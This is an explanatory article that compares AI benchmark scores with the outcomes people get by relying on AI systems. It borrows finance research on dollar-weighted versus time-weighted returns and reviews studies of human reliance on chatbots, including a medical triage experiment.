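# AI benchmark performance and the results people get when they rely on it

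## Benchmark scores, reliance and the two ways of measuring a return

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as exam questions, programming tasks or descriptions of patients with a known diagnosis. A system's benchmark score is its average result on these cases, usually with each case weighted equally. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers look at them when choosing between models.

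People use the system less evenly than the benchmark tests it. They bring it some kinds of problem far more often than others. They check some answers and act on others without checking, and occasionally one answer matters more than the previous hundred. Their results can therefore be worse than the score suggests, or better if they mostly use the system for what it does well.

Finance has an exact way to describe this kind of gap. A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them. Those people often earn a different rate of return from the fund itself, because they hold more of it at some times than at others. Applying this idea to AI is an analogy, and it isn't an established term among AI researchers. The analogy is useful because finance scholars have spent nearly two decades disputing what the gap shows, and in the process they uncovered a mistake that would be easy to repeat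 with AI.

### Benchmark scores and reliance

Suppose a woman filling in her own tax return asks a chatbot ten questions. Nine of the answers are correct, which would be a score of 90% if the questions were a benchmark. Those nine concern small matters, such as which box her bank interest goes in, and she checks the printed instructions for them anyway. The tenth question is whether she can deduct the cost of turning a bedroom into an office. The chatbot's answer is yes, which is wrong. She enters the deduction, which is worth more than everything else she asked about, and months later she owes the tax and a penalty.

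Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. It differs from asking for output, since she asked ten questions but used only one answer to decide what to write on the form. It also differs from saying that one trusts the system, since she might tell a pollster that she distrusts chatbots and still claim the deduction. Overreliance is acting on wrong output, as she did with the deduction, or using the system when doing without it would work better. Underreliance is rejecting or never seeking output that would have helped. An example would be if the chatbot had correctly told her that she could pay her tax in instalments, and she had ignored this and borrowed the money at a high rate of interest.

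A person's reliance pattern is how their reliance is spread over tasks, moments and stakes. The chatbot, with the same 90% score, would have done her no harm if its one error had been about the bank interest, where she was checking its answers. The harm also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what she would have done without the chatbot and how well that would have gone. If she would have claimed the deduction anyway, the wrong answer left her no worse off.

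### Time-weighted and dollar-weighted returns

Suppose a fund gains 50% in one year and loses 20% in the next. A dollar left in the fund grows to $1.50 and then shrinks to $1.20. Steady growth of about 9.5% a year would give the same result, since 1.095 × 1.095 is about 1.20. This 9.5% is the fund's time-weighted return. Over n years, it is the nth root of the product of the yearly growth factors (here 1.5 and 0.8), minus 1. Each year counts equally, no matter when investors add or withdraw money, so the measure is a fair way to judge a fund manager, who cannot control when clients' money arrives.

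Now take an investor who starts with $100 in this fund and adds $850 after the good first year. Her $100 has become $150, so she goes into the second year with $1,000, and the 20% loss leaves her with $800. She has paid in $950. Her dollar-weighted return is the single yearly rate at which her deposits, each counted from the day she made it, would have turned into her final balance. Accountants call this the internal rate of return. With x for the yearly growth factor, the first $100 grows for two years and the $850 for one:

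100x² + 850x = 800

The solution is x ≈ 0.855, which means this investor lost about 14.5% a year. That figure and the fund's gain of 9.5% a year are both correct.

The second figure is also an average of the fund's two yearly returns, but with unequal weights. *The volatility of investor returns* (Dichev and Zheng, 2019) describes the dollar-weighted return as one that weights each period by the capital invested at its start. The exact weights use that capital discounted back to the beginning of the investment at the dollar-weighted rate. In the example, the 50% gain gets a weight of about 8% and the 20% loss about 92%, for an average of −14.5%.

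An investor's return can differ from a stock's return only if the stock's return varies over time and the investor moves money in or out. Dichev and Zheng illustrate this with examples in which a stock rises and then falls back to its starting price, for a return of zero, and an investor with $1,000 in it buys more at the top. If the stock doubles and then halves, buying another $500 gives the investor a return of −10% a year, and buying another $2,000 gives −27%. If the investor buys another $1,000 each time, a rise of 25% followed by a fall of 20% gives −7%, and a rise of 300% followed by a fall of 75% gives −28%.

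### What investors have earned

Dichev (2007), in *What Are Stock Investors' Actual Historical Returns?*, applied the comparison to whole stock markets. He used two published series, the market's total value and its return, to calculate investors' deposits and withdrawals. If a market ends a month worth less than its starting value and the month's return imply, companies must have paid the difference to shareholders. If it ends the month worth more, shareholders must have put new money in.

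On the New York and American Stock Exchanges (NYSE and AMEX), the time-weighted return from 1926 to 2002 was 9.9% a year and the dollar-weighted return was 8.6%. On Nasdaq, the exchange at the centre of the dotcom boom, the figures for 1973 to 2002 were 9.6% and 4.3%. Across 19 stock exchanges outside the United States, the dollar-weighted return was on average 1.5 points a year lower than the time-weighted return. Dichev concluded that investors had probably earned less from shares than economists had thought. In *How to Lose $9 Trillion in a Bull Market*, Zweig (2007) presented the 1.5-point gap to readers of *Money* magazine as a "timing penalty" that investors incur by buying high and selling low.

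The investment research firm Morningstar makes a similar comparison for American funds every year. Ptak (2026), in *Mind the Gap 2026*, pooled nearly 23,000 mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on an exchange like a company's) for the ten years to the end of 2025. The funds returned 9.9% a year, but the average dollar in them earned 8.7%, about an eighth less. The shortfall varied widely by type of fund. In US stock funds the average dollar earned 12.8% against the funds' 13.3%, and in municipal-bond funds it earned 1.1% against 2.2%. These figures are averages over dollars rather than investors, so someone with a million dollars in a fund counts a thousand times as much as someone with a thousand.

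Ptak warns against blaming the result on "dumb money". Good habits can produce a gap too. Someone who invests part of every paycheck has much more in the fund in later years than in early ones, so the later years affect her result most, whatever she thinks about the market. Someone who buys a fund after it has risen hasn't lost the earlier gains, because she didn't own it then.

The gap can also favour the investor. Buffer funds use derivatives to keep returns within a set range, and over the three years that Ptak examined, the average dollar in them earned a higher return than the funds did. According to Dichev and Zheng, company pension plans that promise a fixed benefit have had dollar-weighted returns about one percentage point a year higher than their buy-and-hold returns. The law requires employers to add money when a plan runs short, which happens after markets have fallen.

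### Does the gap measure bad timing?

Keswani and Stolin (2008), in *Dollar-weighted returns to stock investors*, found that Dichev's results depended heavily on the dates and the data. On the NYSE and AMEX, shareholders earned 5.8% a year against the market's 7.5% from 1926 to 1951, but they did slightly better than the market from 1951 to 1977 (9.7% against 9.5%) and from 1977 to 2002. Adding four more years of data reduced the Nasdaq gap from 5.3 percentage points to 2.9. The international result was partly due to the database, which had added a great many companies during the period, and such additions can be mistaken for a large inflow of new investment. When Keswani and Stolin used a more complete set of British share prices, a shortfall of 1.1 points in the United Kingdom became an advantage of 1.3.

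A single window can therefore mislead, even one of 77 years. LeCompte reports in *Dollar-weighted Returns for Equity Investors* that the two economists also ran the comparison over 673 overlapping 25-year periods. The shortfall averaged 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Hayley (2014), in *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns*, raised a deeper objection, which would hold even if the gap were perfectly stable. He describes a game of two rounds, in each of which the player gains or loses 10% with equal chance. Someone who starts with $1 and always plays both rounds ends with $1.21, $0.99, $0.99 or $0.81, which average exactly $1. The corresponding internal rates of return are 10%, −0.5%, −0.5% and −10%, which average −0.25%.

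Next, suppose the player stops if she wins the first round. Half the time she ends with $1.10, and otherwise she plays a second round and ends with $0.99 or $0.81. Her average final wealth is still exactly $1, but her average internal rate of return rises to 2.4%. She has no skill at predicting the rounds. The average rate rises only because a 10% gain over one round is a 10% rate of return, and stopping there keeps that gain from being averaged with the result of a second round.

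Fund investors often do the reverse and add money after good returns, which lowers their measured return by the same mechanism. The weights in a dollar-weighted return must add up to one, so a deposit that raises the weight of later years also lowers the weight of earlier ones, even though the investor has already earned the returns from those years. Hayley gives the example of a ten-period investment in which each period has a weight of about one tenth. If the investor doubles her holding after the first period, that period's weight drops to one nineteenth. If the first period was good, this lowers her average regardless of what happens later.

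The gap between the two returns can be large even when the added money makes a profit. Suppose the fund in the earlier example still gains 50% in the first year but then gains 5% in the second. The investor again starts with $100 and adds $850 between the two years. The fund's time-weighted return is 25.5% a year and hers is 9.4%, a gap of 16 percentage points, although her $850 earned $42.50 more than it would have as cash. In the original example, the gap was 24 points and the same deposit lost $170.

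Two patterns of cash flow can make a dollar-weighted return lower than a time-weighted one. Investors who tend to add money before poor returns end up poorer. Adding money after good returns can also lower the dollar-weighted return, but it does not change investors' expected wealth if the returns that follow are no worse than usual. Hayley calls this second shortfall a hindsight effect.

He also devised a way to separate the two effects in real data. The calculation starts with an imaginary history in which every month has the same average return and no money moves in or out. He inserts the first month's actual return, recalculates the dollar-weighted return over the whole period and notes the change. He then does the same with the first month's actual cash flow, and continues month by month until all the figures are real. The changes from inserting returns add up to the timing effect, because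 each depends on how much money earlier cash flows had exposed to that return. When he inserts a cash flow, all later months still have the same average return, so the change can only reflect returns that have already happened, and the sum of these changes is the hindsight effect.

The year 1929 shows both the hindsight effect and bad timing. Shareholders put in new money equal to 9.4% of what they already held. At that point the return since 1926 was well above the long-run average, so the new money immediately reduced the weight of the good years, a hindsight effect of −0.06 points. The larger pool of savings then lost 29% in 1930 and 44% in 1931, which was bad timing in the ordinary sense.

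Hayley obtained these results over the full periods, in percent a year. The two parts do not add up exactly to the gap because he worked with monthly figures and then converted them to annual ones.

| Market and period | Time-weighted return | Dollar-weighted return | Effect of timing | Hindsight effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE and AMEX, 1926–2002 | 9.87 | 8.61 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| NYSE and AMEX, 1926–2006 | 10.22 | 8.88 | −0.25 | −0.98 |
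| Nasdaq, 1973–2002 | 9.6 | 4.2 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| Nasdaq, 1973–2006 | 10.4 | 7.5 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

On the older exchanges, most of the gap Dichev had found came from hindsight. But most of the Nasdaq gap up to 2002 came from real bad timing, as investors added new money equal to 8.6% of the market's value in 1999 and 13.7% in 2000, just ahead of the crash. Hayley still doubts that the Nasdaq result is a good guide to the future, because it comes from what he regards as one massive event. The timing effect also shrinks as the data extends further past the crash, because a deposit influences the average most when few periods follow it. When he extended the series to 2006 with artificial months of perfectly average returns and no cash flows, the effect still fell from 4.0 percentage points to 2.5.

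Johnston, Hatem and Paul (2015), in *Aggregation and Dollar-Weighted Returns Issues*, call Hayley's way of splitting the gap flawed. They confirm that Dichev's result is sensitive to the period, and argue that the gap depends mainly on the size of the starting balance relative to the ending balance. Some of Hayley's numbers do change with his assumptions. The hindsight effect on the older exchanges is 0.67 points if one assumes an average return of 8% a year and 1.19 points at 12%. But the two-round game does not use the month-by-month procedure, so even if one rejects the split in the table, the game still shows that a dollar-weighted return can fall without anyone losing money.

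Hayley (2018), in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*, later found a problem in the procedure. Muñoz and Vicente (2018), in *Hindsight effect*, had applied a version of it to American stock funds from 1990 to 2016. They started with a gap of 1.80 points a year, and 0.71 points of bad timing remained after they removed the hindsight effect. For the imaginary history, they used each fund's average return over the period. Hayley objects that this makes investors who buy after good months seem to be buying before bad ones, because if returns up to some month are above the average for the whole period, the remaining returns must average below it.

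He tested this on simulated random returns, which nobody could have timed. Over horizons of four to sixteen years, the procedure still attributed roughly a third of the gap to bad timing. A third of 1.80 is 0.60, which leaves Muñoz and Vicente with about 0.1 points. His own main results from 2014 also started from the period's average, though he had tried a range of other values. If anything, the −0.21 in the table overstates how badly shareholders timed their purchases.

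In the most recent exchange, Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) re-examined Morningstar's 2025 study, which covered 2015 to 2024 and also found a gap of 1.2 points. Using the same sample, they attribute 0.10 points a year to poor timing in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*. One of them, Riley (2026), explains the rest in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* with a hypothetical example in which fund returns are random. Investors who chased past returns would show a large gap, but their wealth would depend only on future returns, which their chasing could not affect. Riley limits the claim to investors as a group. Some people, and the owners of some funds, may still lose a good deal, and the research found no sign that investors gain from their timing either.

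Morningstar's study for 2026 came out three months after that paper. In it, Ptak still attributes the whole 1.2-point gap to when investors moved money and how much they moved. The arithmetic is right, and it does not contradict Fulkerson and colleagues, who ask how much of the gap made anyone poorer. The disagreement is over Ptak's suggestion that investors narrow the gap by trading less on recent news. If most of the gap is a hindsight effect, they could narrow it a lot and end up with hardly any more money.

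For broad, diversified holdings, the later work makes a persuasive case that the gap exists but most of it is not lost wealth. Narrow and fashionable holdings look different. Ptak followed the first bitcoin-holding exchange-traded funds from their launch in January 2024 to June 2026. The funds returned 8.5% a year, but the average dollar in them lost 5.8% a year. The largest deposits came after bitcoin had climbed, and many owners sold during the fall that followed. His method does not separate the two kinds of cash flow, and two and a half years is a short period. Still, as with Nasdaq in 2000, people had the most money at stake just when the returns turned bad.

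### From funds to AI systems

In the analogy, a benchmark score corresponds to the fund's time-weighted return, and reliance corresponds to money. The score counts each case once, as the time-weighted return counts each year once. What a person gets from the system depends on how it did in the cases where she relied on it. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because everyone who holds a fund through a given year earns the same return for that year, whereas an AI system can be right for one person and wrong for another on the same day, depending on what each asks.

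As in the dispute over investors, a gap between people's results and a benchmark score does not by itself show that their reliance harmed them. The weighted average can fall merely because people use a system more after it has worked well. The woman with the tax return was worse off because she relied most on the one answer that was wrong, and without the chatbot she would have left the deduction out. The open question about AI is whether people commonly rely on a system more in the cases where it serves them worse than what they would otherwise have done.

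## Theory: weighting an AI system's results by reliance and stakes

To find out whether people rely on an AI system more where it serves them worse, we have to compare how much they rely on each answer with how good that answer is. The usual measure of how two quantities vary together is their covariance. Here it is positive if people rely most on the answers that tend to be right, and negative if they rely most on those that tend to be wrong.

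### From a plain average to a weighted one

Let r be the system's result in a case, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be the weight of that case. The weighted score is the sum of w × r over all cases, divided by the sum of the weights. For any set of cases,

weighted score = average of r + Cov(w, r) / average of w

The covariance of weight w and result r is the average of w × r minus the product of their separate averages. Dividing it by the average weight gives the weighted score minus the plain average, so the two scores differ only if weight and result are correlated. Even if someone acts on only one answer in fifty, her reliance-weighted score will match the benchmark score as long as those answers are as accurate as the rest.

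Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 medical questions, 90 of them routine and 10 urgent. The chatbot is right on 95% of the routine questions and 60% of the urgent ones, for a plain average of 91.5%. People act on 30% of the routine answers, since they can often wait or look the matter up, and on 90% of the urgent ones. They therefore act on 27 routine answers, of which 25.65 are right on average, and 9 urgent answers, of which 5.4 are right on average. The reliance-weighted score is 31.05 / 36, or 86.25%. In the identity, the average weight is 0.36 and the covariance is −0.0189. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives the gap between the weighted score and the plain average, −5.25 percentage points.

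A weak relationship is enough to produce a gap of this size. Survey researchers have a similar problem when the people who respond differ from those who don't, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) uses a formula that Meng published in 2018 to analyse it. The algebra is the identity above with weights of 1 and 0. For answers that people either act on or ignore, it becomes

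gap = correlation between reliance and accuracy × √(share ignored / share acted on) × standard deviation of the results

Here people ignore 64 answers and act on 36, so the middle factor is 1.33. With a standard deviation of 0.28, a correlation of only −0.14 is enough to produce a gap of −5.25 points. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger benchmark with the same mix of questions would have the same gap.

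So far, every answer that someone acts on has counted equally. If an urgent decision matters 20 times as much as a routine one, the nine urgent answers have a total weight of 180 and the 27 routine ones a total weight of 27, and the score falls to 64.6%. The multiplier is a value judgement. A multiplier of 5 would give a score of 73.1%, and 100 would give 61.0%. No multiplier can bring the score below 60%, the accuracy on urgent questions.

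These figures assume that, within each type, people are as likely to act on a wrong answer as on a right one. Suppose instead that people spot all the mistakes in the routine answers and one of the four mistakes in the urgent ones. They still act on 27 routine answers and 9 urgent ones, but now 33 of those 36 (91.7%) are right. This is slightly above the plain average, even though people rely most heavily on the chatbot in the cases it handles worst.

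### What people would have done otherwise

The weighted score of 64.6% doesn't account for how well people would have decided without the chatbot. Of the nine urgent answers that people act on, 5.4 are right on average. If people on their own would make the right decision in 50% of urgent cases, they would have got 4.5 right, so the chatbot helps. If they would do so in 70% of cases, they would have got 6.3 right, so the chatbot does harm. The weighted score is the same either way, so a low score is not in itself evidence of harm. A high score isn't evidence of benefit either, since people might have done better with another source, such as a pharmacy leaflet.

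To measure benefit, one can replace r with d, the difference between the chatbot's result and the result the person would have had without it. With w as the share of answers that people act on, this gives

average gain per case = average of w × average of d + Cov(w, d)

Suppose people on their own are right on 80% of routine questions and 70% of urgent ones. The chatbot is then 15 points better than they are on routine questions and 10 points worse on urgent ones. Over 100 questions, people who rely on it gain 4.05 correct decisions on routine questions and lose 0.9 on urgent ones, for a net gain of 3.15. Had they relied on the chatbot at the same overall rate but evenly across both types, they would have gained 4.5, so the negative covariance reduces their gain by 1.35. Relying on the chatbot leaves them worse off only if an urgent decision matters more than 4.5 times as much as a routine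 one. If it matters 20 times as much, the net loss is equivalent to about 14 correct routine decisions.

How much an AI system helps depends on how well people would do without it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, built two sets of maths problems, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, was right 66% of the time on each. People were right 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. Handing a problem to the AI therefore lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points on the first set and raises it by 43 on the second.

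Participants made 60 practice choices between a human and the AI, seeing the result each time, and then chose one or the other for ten problems of each type. Among those given a named AI with a human-like manner, 34% chose the AI for both sets. That choice yields an average of 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for using the AI only on the hard set and 10.1 for using humans throughout. These participants relied on the AI too much and got 1.2 fewer right answers on average as a result, but they still did better than they would have without any AI. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as a nameless black box, only 15% of participants chose it for both sets.

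### When people choose the questions

People bring different questions to a system they think is brilliant than to one they think is mediocre, whereas the medical example kept the questions the same whatever the chatbot's quality. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) includes this difference in its definition of performance. An ordinary evaluation fixes the share p(x) of each question x and adds up p(x) × t(x), where t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The paper replaces p(x) with h(x|f), the share of use that people give to question x when the model is f. A better model then changes the total directly, by answering more questions correctly, and indirectly, because people use it for different things.

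The indirect effect can outweigh the direct one. Vafa and his co-authors say that one model dominates another if it correctly answers every question that the other does. The dominating model scores at least as well on any fixed set of questions. But suppose people use it only for a question it gets wrong, and use the weaker model only for a question that model gets right. The dominating model then scores 0% in use and the weaker one 100%. This proves that the order can reverse, but it gives little evidence of how often it does, because the proof sets no limit on how badly people choose their questions.

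In their more realistic example, two models do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user works out that the first model is only good for arithmetic and uses it only for that. She sees the second model solve some advanced problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model correctly answers 100% of the questions she gives it, and the second 67%.

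The second model may still be better for her, since it gives her 200 right answers and the first gives her only 100. Suppose each right answer is one unit better than having no answer, and each wrong one is c units worse. The first model is then worth 100 to her and the second 200 − 100c. She does better with the second model as long as a wrong answer harms her less than a right one helps her. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, as it might for an engineer calculating the load on a beam, she is better off with the first model, even though it can do less.

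### Can people tell where a model will fail?

The reversal depends on people misjudging what a model can do, so Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements from survey participants. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and said whether they wanted to change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change them.

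They then compared eight language models, including GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, using BERT's predictions of people's beliefs instead of their actual beliefs. A model did well on their measure if people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about the ones it got wrong. For a user who acts on an answer when she is at least 50% confident in it, right and wrong answers count equally. For a user who requires 99% confidence, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones. GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and the runner-up scored 0.528. At the 99% threshold GPT-4 scored lowest, with 0.379, though the other seven were only slightly higher, between 0.381 and 0.392.

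Such small differences, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, are weak evidence for a ranking. At the 99% threshold, the measure depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong. That confidence averaged about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much smaller model that came out best. Because the measure divides by the weighted number of right and wrong answers, GPT-4's lower number of mistakes barely improves its score at this threshold. The result suggests that people were no better at guessing where the strongest model would fail than where a weak one would, but it does not establish that cautious users would have got worse results from GPT-4.

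All eight models are now long out of date, but the way people form beliefs about a system probably changes more slowly. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. When participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on maths problems, they gave human difficulty about half as much weight as when they predicted another person's. ChatGPT's actual success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), tests designed for humans have a similar weakness. A few exam questions can test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in familiar ways, which the questions will catch. Language models can answer those questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would.

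People also tend to assume that an AI's ability at one task indicates its ability at others. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) assumed this even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with scripted AI answers, so their results don't depend on the quality of any particular model. They had 240 people work through ten questions in each of three tasks, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time in checking grammar, 60% in planning travel and 90% in answering questions about pictures. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the correct answer.

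Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who doesn't know how a system works can reasonably treat its performance on one task as some evidence about another. Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, requires. This is harder to excuse, and it matters because these estimates strongly predicted whether participants used the AI.

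Still, participants left more questions to the AI in travel planning and picture questions than in grammar, where it was worst. The covariance across the three tasks was therefore positive, and the AI's average accuracy in the cases where people used it must have been above the plain average of 60%. People can thus rely on an AI in roughly the right places even when their beliefs about it are crude and slow to change. But the conditions were favourable, because participants found out at once whether the AI had been right and its accuracy differed enormously between tasks. The woman with the home office, by contrast, learned that the chatbot was wrong only when the tax authority wrote to her.

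### Failures that users cannot see

A weighted score can fall below a benchmark score even if users don't tend to pick the wrong questions. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI model to a bridge. The pylons are questions that the model answers reliably, and its answers get riskier towards the middle of each span between them. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span beneath them averages 6.8 metres. The covariance identity gives the same figure. Length is both the weight and the result here, so the covariance is the variance of the lengths, which is 9, and 5 + 9/5 = 6.8.

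If the pylons stand at random points, the average span beneath the walker is twice the average span of the bridge, and her expected squared error is also twice what the average span implies. Adding pylons shortens every span but leaves this factor of two unchanged. Gans suggests this as a reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. His result assumes that users' questions fall evenly along the bridge. The penalty would vanish if a benchmark drew its questions the same way users do, and users could do better than the average span implies if developers put most pylons where people ask most.

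The more useful part of the model concerns what users can see. Gans gives each user an alternative to the AI and a tolerance for error, which is lower when more is at stake. A user who can't see the spans must accept or refuse the whole bridge. If she tolerates an average of up to 6 metres, the 5-metre figure would lead her to accept it when she should refuse. A user who can see the spans gains from the same bridge, because she crosses the short ones and goes another way where they are long. In the random version of the model, she always gains something, however few pylons there are.

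### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

Few users see the spans perfectly, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate the loss from their mistakes in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They consider someone who forms her own opinion, sees the AI's recommendation, and chooses between the two. Her reliance level is the share of cases in which she follows the AI when the two disagree. She can follow it too often or too rarely, and she can also follow it in the wrong cases.

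Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right about 90% of the 50 sharp scans and 30% of the 50 blurred ones. The doctor's results depend on when she follows the AI.

| When the doctor follows the AI | Right diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 40 |
| Always | 60 |
| Half the time, for sharp and blurred scans alike | 50 |
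| 70% of the time, for sharp and blurred scans alike | 54 |
| 70% of the time, including all the sharp scans | 72 |
| For all the sharp scans and none of the blurred ones | 80 |

Guo and colleagues use the better result of never following the AI and always following it as a baseline, here 60 correct diagnoses, and the best achievable result as a benchmark, here 80. The doctor who follows the AI 70% of the time without regard to the type of scan gets 54 right. If she followed it equally often but on the best choice of scans, she would get 72 right. The 8 diagnoses between 72 and 80 are her reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The 18 between 54 and 72 are her discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 20 diagnoses between baseline and benchmark, which gives 40% and 90%. These add up to more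 than 100% because she does worse than she would by always following the AI.

Making people more sceptical of an AI can worsen their results even when they rely on it too much. If this doctor cut her rate from 70% to the ideal 50% without getting any better at choosing when to rely on the AI, she would get 50 diagnoses right instead of 54. The AI is better than she is on average, so each scan she takes back at random is more likely to lose her a correct diagnosis than to gain her one. In the formula for the average gain, her reliance level is the average of w, and her ability to tell the cases apart determines the covariance.

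Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. They did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that even choosing perfectly when to follow it would barely have improved on always following it.

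The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well one assumes an ideal decision-maker could do. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed data as the true distribution of cases, so when each question is unique, their ideal decision-maker in effect knows which answer will turn out to be right. No real person could do that. They reached the same conclusions with a less demanding ideal that groups similar questions together. The method also doesn't show whether people misjudge the AI or themselves. It covers only choices between two recommendations, so it doesn't apply to someone who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft.

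### The hindsight effect in usage data

Records of AI use are open to the same mistake Hayley found in the debate over investors' returns. Suppose a tool is right half the time, regardless of the user or the question. Each user asks one question, then asks three more if the answer is right or one more if it is wrong.

Users whose first answer was right get four answers in total, of which 2.5 are right on average, for a score of 62.5%. Users whose first answer was wrong get two in total, of which 0.5 is right on average, for a score of 25%. The two groups are equally large, so the average of users' own scores is 43.75%. But the tool was right half the time on every question, and no one lost anything by asking more or fewer questions. Dividing the total number of right answers by the total number of questions gives 3 out of 6, or 50%.

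As with investors who add money after good returns, the extra use makes a lucky start count for less in the average. Nie, Tian and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). If someone has several options and uses each one more after it does well, the average result recorded for each option tends to understate how good it is. In their simplest example, a person tries two options once each and then uses the better performer a third time. If both options succeed half the time, the average recorded for each is again 43.75%.

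The bias goes the other way if users stop after a success, like the player in Hayley's two-round game. If a tool is right half the time and users ask a second question only after a wrong answer, half of them score 100% and the others average 25%, so the average across users is 62.5%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the net effect of the two habits can be positive or negative. Both habits are plausible among chatbot users, who may come back because the last answer was good or keep asking until they get one they like.

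Pooling all the answers removes the bias in both examples, but only because the tool is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time for half the users and 20% for the other half, and that users again ask three more questions after a success and one more after a failure. The pooled score is then 56%, the average of users' own scores is 46%, and the tool's accuracy for the average user is 50%. The pooled score is correctly above 50%, because users whose needs the tool suits ask more questions. The relevant covariance is therefore between how much people use a system and how well it performs afterwards, since a covariance with its past performance can come from chance alone.

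### Where the comparison with investing fails

Investors usually decide how much money to risk and when, and they can hold cash until a better moment. People who bring a question to a chatbot often cannot choose its stakes, and they cannot always wait to ask it. Someone who gets chest pain on a Sunday night did not choose to have more riding on that answer than on last week's question about vitamins. A low stakes-weighted score in such cases may reflect when emergencies happen and how well the system handles them, rather than bad judgement by the user.

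Investment gains and losses are also all measured in money, so Morningstar can add them up across millions of investors. There is no agreed way to weigh an hour of wasted work against a missed stroke, so a factor like 20 in the medical example will always be open to dispute. An evaluator can show how the score changes with the factor, or report urgent and routine cases separately. Separate reporting avoids having to choose a factor but doesn't produce a single figure to compare with a benchmark score.

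Finally, people differ in what they would do without an AI system. Two investors who leave the same fund can put their money in the same savings account at the same interest rate. But of two people who ask a chatbot about a sick child, one might otherwise phone a sister who is a nurse, and the other might have nobody to ask. Suppose that, without the chatbot, half of its users would decide correctly in 70% of urgent cases and the other half in 50%. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would then have an average effect of zero on the urgent decisions where people follow it, but it would harm the first group and help the second.

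## Laboratory experiments: people assisted by models that do well alone

The calculations so far have assumed that the system gives the same answer to a case no matter who asks. This is true in a benchmark, because testers give the model the full text of every question. A user has to decide what to type and how to interpret the reply, so her results can fall short of the benchmark score even if she relies on the system equally in every case.

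Researchers can give the same cases to a model alone, to people who have the model's help, and to people who don't. The difference between the model's results and those of the assisted people shows how much performance is lost when people use the model to make decisions. Comparing assisted and unassisted people shows whether the model helped.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't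 know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they had happened at home, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Their results therefore give a direct estimate of how people would have done without being assigned a model.

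When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its rate somewhat below 50%. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time and people did so about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the control group and any of the chatbot groups.

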